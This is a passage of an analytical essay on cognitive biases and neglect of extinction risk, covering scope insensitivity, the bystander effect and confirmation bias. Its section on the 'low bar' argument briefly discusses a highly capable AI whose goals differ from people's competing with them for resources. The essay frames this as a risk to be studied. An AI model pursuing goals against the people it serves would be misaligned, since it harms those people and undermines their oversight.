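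That looks like scope insensitivity, which Coleman's team tried to correct. They asked half of a sample of 1,000 Americans how likely it would have to be that everyone in a city of one million would die before that risk became the top priority. They then asked the same people the same question about the whole world. Thinking about the city first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent, so the comparison made people more sensitive to scale. But it had no significant effect on how they divided limited resources between extinction and other issues.

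In another experiment, people spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. The training didn't change their priorities either, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 per cent to 5 per cent.

This counts against Yudkowsky's explanation, because if scope insensitivity were the main reason people give extinction a low priority, reducing it should have raised that priority at least a little. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed. That conclusion may be too strong, because on the same scale, the average answer leaned slightly towards extinction in the first experiment and slightly towards other issues in the second. Both experiments were also brief online exercises, and years of public argument might have a larger effect.

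### The bystander effect

The bystander effect concerns what people do once they suspect there is a danger. Yudkowsky's chapter describes experiments that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley ran in the 1960s, after newspapers reported that 38 witnesses had done nothing while a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York. (Researchers have since questioned that account.)

In one experiment, smoke came from under a door while people sat in a room. When people were alone, 75 per cent left to report it. In groups of three, someone reported it only 38 per cent of the time. When a participant sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, the participant reported it 10 per cent of the time, even as the room grew hazy.

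Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, also had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms. One of the voices was a recording of someone who appeared to have a seizure and begged for help. Of the students who thought nobody else was listening, 85 per cent went for help before the voice cut out. This fell to 62 per cent when they thought one other person could hear, and to 31 per cent when they thought four others could. Many of those who didn't go for help had trembling hands and asked afterwards if the victim was all right, so they weren't indifferent.

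Psychologists usually give two explanations. Diffusion of responsibility means that each person feels less obliged to act because someone else could. In pluralistic ignorance, people who are unsure whether something is an emergency look to others for clues while trying to look calm themselves, so everyone sees calm faces and concludes that nothing is wrong.

Yudkowsky uses this to answer a question he often gets: if an existential risk is real, why aren't more people doing something about it? He suggests it is partly because everyone is asking that question and waiting to see what others do.

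He also claims that larger groups are less likely to act collectively, and says that five bystanders helped the seizure victim 31 per cent of the time. That misreads the experiment. The 31 per cent is the rate for each person who believed that four others were listening. Darley and Latané give a formula for the chance that at least one of a group helps, and it produces almost the same figure for every group size:

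One bystander: 85 per cent

Two bystanders: 1 − 0.38² ≈ 86 per cent

Five bystanders: 1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 84 per cent.

Help would have come more slowly with five, but the victim was about as likely to get it by the end of the seizure.

In the smoke experiment, if each of the three people had been as likely to report the smoke as a person alone, someone would have reported it about 98 per cent of the time (1 − 0.25³). The actual figure was 38 per cent, probably because the people could see each other. The students on the intercom may have felt less responsible, but they couldn't see others staying calm and be reassured by it. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but together they suggest that pluralistic ignorance does more harm to a group than diffusion of responsibility does. Pluralistic ignorance also fits extinction risk better, since people can see how others are reacting.

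### Fights caught on camera

Later research supports the basic finding about individuals. A 2011 meta-analysis by Fischer and colleagues found a small to medium effect, which was weaker when the emergency was clearly dangerous. That makes sense if much of the problem is uncertainty about whether there is an emergency.

The evidence is more encouraging for victims. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) studied security footage of 219 real street conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster in England. At least one bystander intervened in 91 per cent of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would by about 10 per cent. The researchers counted fairly mild acts, such as a calming gesture, as well as pulling an attacker away. Earlier studies based on police files or observers in bars found rates from 11 to 74 per cent, though video probably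 captures more of what happens.

The footage is consistent with the experiments. Victims usually got help even though most bystanders did nothing. On average, about 16 were present and fewer than four stepped in. A street fight is also easier to recognize as an emergency than smoke coming under a door, which might be harmless.

### From minutes to decades

Whether these findings apply to extinction depends partly on how many people need to act. One person is enough to report smoke or call an ambulance, but reducing the risk of a pandemic or a nuclear war takes many people working for years. Suppose an emergency needs three helpers out of five. If each person helps with probability 0.85, the chance of getting at least three is 97 per cent. At 0.31, it is 18 per cent. Reluctance that hardly matters in the seizure experiment could therefore be disastrous for a problem that needs widespread effort.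 The figures from street fights offer little reassurance here, because they measure how often at least one person steps in.

The students on the intercom, however, had only six minutes and couldn't talk to each other, and those who hadn't responded within three minutes never did. Over decades, people can investigate a danger, argue about it and put someone in charge. Most societies give this kind of job to governments, and the Americans that Coleman and colleagues surveyed rated governments as the most able to reduce extinction risk and ordinary citizens as the least. Leaving the problem to the government may be a sensible choice for a citizen, provided the government is working on it.

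Other people's calm can also be good evidence. If specialists have studied a danger and aren't worried, that is a reason to worry less. Nobody in the smoky room knew more than anyone else, so their calm wasn't evidence of safety. Specialists' calm can mislead in the same way when they are also judging the danger by how everyone else reacts.

Governments may also do too little even if every leader understands the danger perfectly. Every country benefits when one of them prevents a global catastrophe, so each has an incentive to let the others pay. Pluralistic ignorance is a more specific explanation, which predicts that people worry about extinction more than they think others do. Researchers could test this by asking people how worried they are and how worried they think everyone else is. There is one hint of this in Coleman's survey, where the median American participant thought the world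 spends 2 per cent of its income on preventing extinction and should spend 11 per cent.

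## Objections to explaining neglect by bias

### Football and values

Yudkowsky closed by asking why the nation spends so much on football and so little on existential threats. A blogger for The New Atlantis immediately objected that people disagree about what the existential threats are, and that they have to settle this through politics and persuasion because it involves values "beyond the reach of mere rationality". The blogger also thought Yudkowsky's picture of society as irrational and stupid was far too simple, and wrote that if we spent all our money on preventing extinction, "we would lose sight of life itself".

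Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have proposed spending all our money on giant risks. The blogger paraphrased him as complaining that we spend "so little", and someone can believe that and still enjoy football. One reader commented on the post that a good homeowner insures the house. A homeowner can do that without spending their whole income on insurance.

Still, the claim that we spend too little needs evidence about how much a precaution would reduce the risk, which psychology can't provide. Suppose spending $100 million on some precaution would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. With 6.8 billion people alive in 2009, that would save an average of 6,800 lives at about $15,000 each, which is a bargain. If the same money lowered the chance by only one in a billion, each life would cost about $15 million, and a government could probably save more people by spending it on roads or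 hospitals. Counting future generations would make the precaution look much better in both cases.

The football comparison is also weak evidence of irrationality. A fan who buys a ticket gets to watch a game. If the fan gives the money to a project that protects everyone, the fan's own share of the benefit is too small to notice. So a population of rational but fairly selfish people would also spend a lot on football and little on preventing extinction.

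Society also doesn't neglect every threat of this kind. In the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), from the Oxford meeting where Yudkowsky also spoke, David Morrison wrote that astronomers had already catalogued more than 80 per cent of the most dangerous asteroids near Earth, though no global organisation had taken responsibility for planning how to deal with one. Nobody remembers an impact that large, so if availability bias alone determined what society neglects, nobody would pay for the search. In another abstract, Jonathan Wiener offers an explanation based on institutions. Societies can learn from experience how to deal with pollution or the depletion of a shared resource, but rare catastrophes don't give the visible early warnings that usually prompt political action.

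The blogger has a point about oversimplification. Yudkowsky's chapter suggests about ten reasons why more people don't act against existential risks, and all of them concern the psychology of individuals rather than institutions. For example, people may prefer charities that are more likely to succeed, or films may have taught them that the world gets saved in the end.

The objection about values has limits. If one person puts the risk of extinction at 5 per cent and another at 1 in 15 million, they disagree about a fact, whatever their values. The blogger also agreed in the comments that people make "a lot of very poor and senseless decisions", particularly on a global level.

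### "It's a low bar"

A writer on the Foresight Institute's blog accepted that people decide badly, but called Yudkowsky's talk and Anna Salamon's "one of the best arguments for developing AI as fast as possible", a conclusion Yudkowsky would have opposed. The idea came from an earlier talk by Ron Arkin about using simple, rule-based AI to make ethical decisions on battlefields. Arkin argued that soldiers make these decisions so badly that even a crude, error-prone program could do better. The writer applied Arkin's quip, "It's a low bar", to human decisions in general. On this view, a machine would need only human-level perception and rational decision-making to decide better than people.

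This assumes that the machine would be trying to do what we want, which is fairly reasonable in Arkin's example because people write the rules and the program has one narrow job. But the biases in Yudkowsky's talk are errors about how likely things are and how much is at stake. An agent without them is better at getting what it wants, whatever that is. For example, a burglar who judges accurately when people will be out is more successful at burglary.

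According to Wood (2009), Salamon's talk on the first morning of the summit, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, compared intelligence to a lever and argued that a smarter agent has more ways to achieve its goal. According to press reports excerpted by Andy Ross, she worried that if people and a very capable AI had different goals, they could compete for the same resources. The scientist Stephen Wolfram was less concerned, because he thought an AI that existed only to find new knowledge would gain nothing by killing us. But Salamon's point about resources applies to such an AI too, since a search for knowledge can use up any amount of energy and material.

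The Foresight writer argued that future AIs would deserve moral concern and could be more valuable than we are. If so, a world run by machines might be a good one even if they didn't share our goals. But this argument assumes that intelligence brings with it whatever makes a life valuable. The writer also adapted a principle from Kant, that we should treat every sentient intelligence as an end and never merely as a means. Machines that followed this principle would have to protect people, but rational decision-making doesn't guarantee that they would follow it.

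If human judgment is as poor as Yudkowsky says, people will also judge poorly when they design AI. In the chapter, he gives his own early view of AI as an example of the affect heuristic. When he first thought about future technologies, he expected the largest benefits from AI, and it gave him "not the least anxiety". His enthusiasm for AI had made it seem safe. After working through the problems in more detail, he decided that the most powerful technologies also had the most difficult risks.

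### The biases of believers

People who expect a catastrophe can also be biased. In *Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases*, a lecture at the Oxford conference, James Hughes (2008) described millennialism, the belief that a sudden and total transformation of the world is coming, as common to all cultures. He listed four biases that typically go with it: over-optimism, over-pessimism, fatalism and messianism (faith in a saviour). He argued that modern hopes and fears about technology reflect the same psychology.

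These biases would distort judgments about extinction in different directions. Over-pessimism exaggerates the danger, while over-optimism makes precautions seem unnecessary and fatalism makes them seem useless. Messianism could lead a small group to believe that saving everyone is up to them. As an example, a critic could cite Yudkowsky's remark on the panel after his talk, reported by The New Atlantis, that after he recognised the danger, "it never occurred to me not to save the world".

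Steve Rayner made a related argument at Oxford. According to the abstract, prophecies of doom typically involve a superhuman force and a moral demand to change how we live, and modern predictions share these features even when the people making them claim a scientific basis. A superintelligent machine fits the role of the superhuman force fairly well.

This is a good objection to using psychology to explain only one side's views. Most of the biases Yudkowsky listed in the talk would make people worry too little, and some of those Hughes listed would make them worry too much. Nobody has measured which are stronger. People who already think a risk is large are also more likely to spend their careers studying it, which may raise specialists' average estimate of the risk.

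The long record of failed prophecies also counts against the doomsayers, though slightly less than it seems to, because if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to count it. Failed predictions of smaller disasters are fairer evidence.

Hughes proposed that knowing about these biases helps people separate "grounded assessments" of new technologies from the psychological baggage. He did not conclude that the warnings are false. A cult's prediction of an asteroid impact can be correct even if its reasons are terrible.

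### Facts before psychology

Yudkowsky makes much the same point in the chapter's section "A final caution". He writes that anyone who suspects a psychological error should first show that the person has their facts wrong, because if the facts are right, the psychology hardly matters. He imagines a critic who calls a novel about an asteroid strike apocalyptic and naive. That may be a fair review of the novel, but working out how often asteroids hit the Earth requires astronomy and the historical record.

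Yudkowsky thinks some accusations of bias are safer than others. If you accuse someone of the conjunction fallacy, you naturally list the details that make their story improbable, which brings you back to the facts. An accusation of conformity is riskier, because you can make it without knowing anything about the danger.

The caution applies to his own talk. Even if everyone who ignores extinction does so because of the five biases he listed, the risk could still be tiny. To show that it's large, Yudkowsky would have needed evidence about pathogens, weapons or machines, and the live report has none. The biases do weaken the argument against him that the danger can't be serious if so few people worry about it.

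### Better arguments for the same beliefs

The chapter's other warning is that learning about biases can make people reason worse. The argument starts from confirmation bias, which Peter Wason demonstrated in 1960. He told people that the sequence 2-4-6 fitted a rule, and asked them to work out the rule by proposing other sequences. Someone who suspected "numbers increasing by two" would try 8-10-12, hear that it fitted, and confidently announce that rule. The real rule was any three numbers in ascending order. Only 21 per cent of people found it, because most tried only sequences they expected to fit.

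The bias is stronger when people care about the answer. They look harder for flaws in evidence they dislike, which psychologists call motivated scepticism or disconfirmation bias. A simple calculation shows how much damage this can do. Suppose you think a claim is 60 per cent likely, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. You then read ten equally good studies, five for and five against, each of which should double or halve the odds. Together they cancel out, and you should stay at 60 per cent. But if you find excuses to dismiss three of the five you dislike, the odds become

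1.5 × 2⁵ ÷ 2² = 12 to 1, or about 92 per cent.

Someone who starts at 40 per cent and dismisses three of the studies against their view ends up at 8 per cent, so the two of you disagree more after reading the same ten studies. Skill at finding faults makes this worse, because if you could find fault with all five studies against your view, you would reach 98 per cent.

Yudkowsky's evidence that this happens is a pair of experiments that Taber and Lodge reported in 2000. Students read arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. They rated arguments for their own side more favourably, put more time and effort into attacking the other side's, and chose to read sources they agreed with. After reading a balanced set of arguments, they held more extreme views than before. All these effects were larger in students who felt strongly about the issue and in those who knew more about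 politics.

The finding about more extreme views is the weakest. When Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later gave Americans evidence on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, they found no such backlash. People who changed their views generally moved towards the evidence. That doesn't rule out uneven scrutiny, since someone can judge unwelcome evidence too harshly and still learn a little from it.

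Taber and Lodge also measured knowledge of politics, not of biases, so they didn't test Yudkowsky's claim that a list of biases gives people more ammunition, though it is a plausible extension of their result. Learning the list might also lead some people to check their own reasoning. Yudkowsky thinks it is better to know about biases than not to, as long as you remember that "the one whom you must watch above all is yourself".

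### Twenty minutes on stage

In the chapter, Yudkowsky writes that he avoids discussing research on overconfidence unless he has already covered confirmation bias, so that he can warn people not to apply the research only to their opponents. If he followed that rule on stage and had no time for confirmation bias, that might explain why reports of the talk don't mention overconfidence.

The warning takes up about 140 words in the chapter, short enough to read aloud in a minute. Yudkowsky therefore had time to tell the audience to apply all this to themselves first, though probably not to go through the experiments behind the advice. No eyewitness mentions such a warning, and the live report goes straight from the bystander effect to football, but a condensed report could easily have left it out.

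If he did give it, it made little impression. The blogger's account begins by saying that Yudkowsky talked about "how stupid people are", and Khan's summary begins "Most people are stupid." Khan may have supplied the insult himself, since elsewhere in his post he mentions "the reality that most of the human race are morons" while discussing a different talk. But neither seems to have taken the talk as a lesson about their own mistakes.

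The blogger also found Yudkowsky "unnecessarily condescending", more so than any other speaker, and made the same complaint about the panel, where the audience also seemed uncomfortable with him. A commenter who had read Yudkowsky for years had heard this criticism before and now believed it "a little more", but agreed with him that our standard of sanity is very low. David Orban's review described the talk without complaining about its tone.

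The tone matters because people look hardest for flaws in what they don't want to hear, and few people want to hear that they are crazy. On the panel, Aubrey de Grey argued for "embarrassing people" to make them see how wrong they are, as The New Atlantis reported. Peter Thiel said his own bias was against that approach. He said people have different cultures and values and may have deep-seated reasons for what they believe, so he preferred to try hard to explain.
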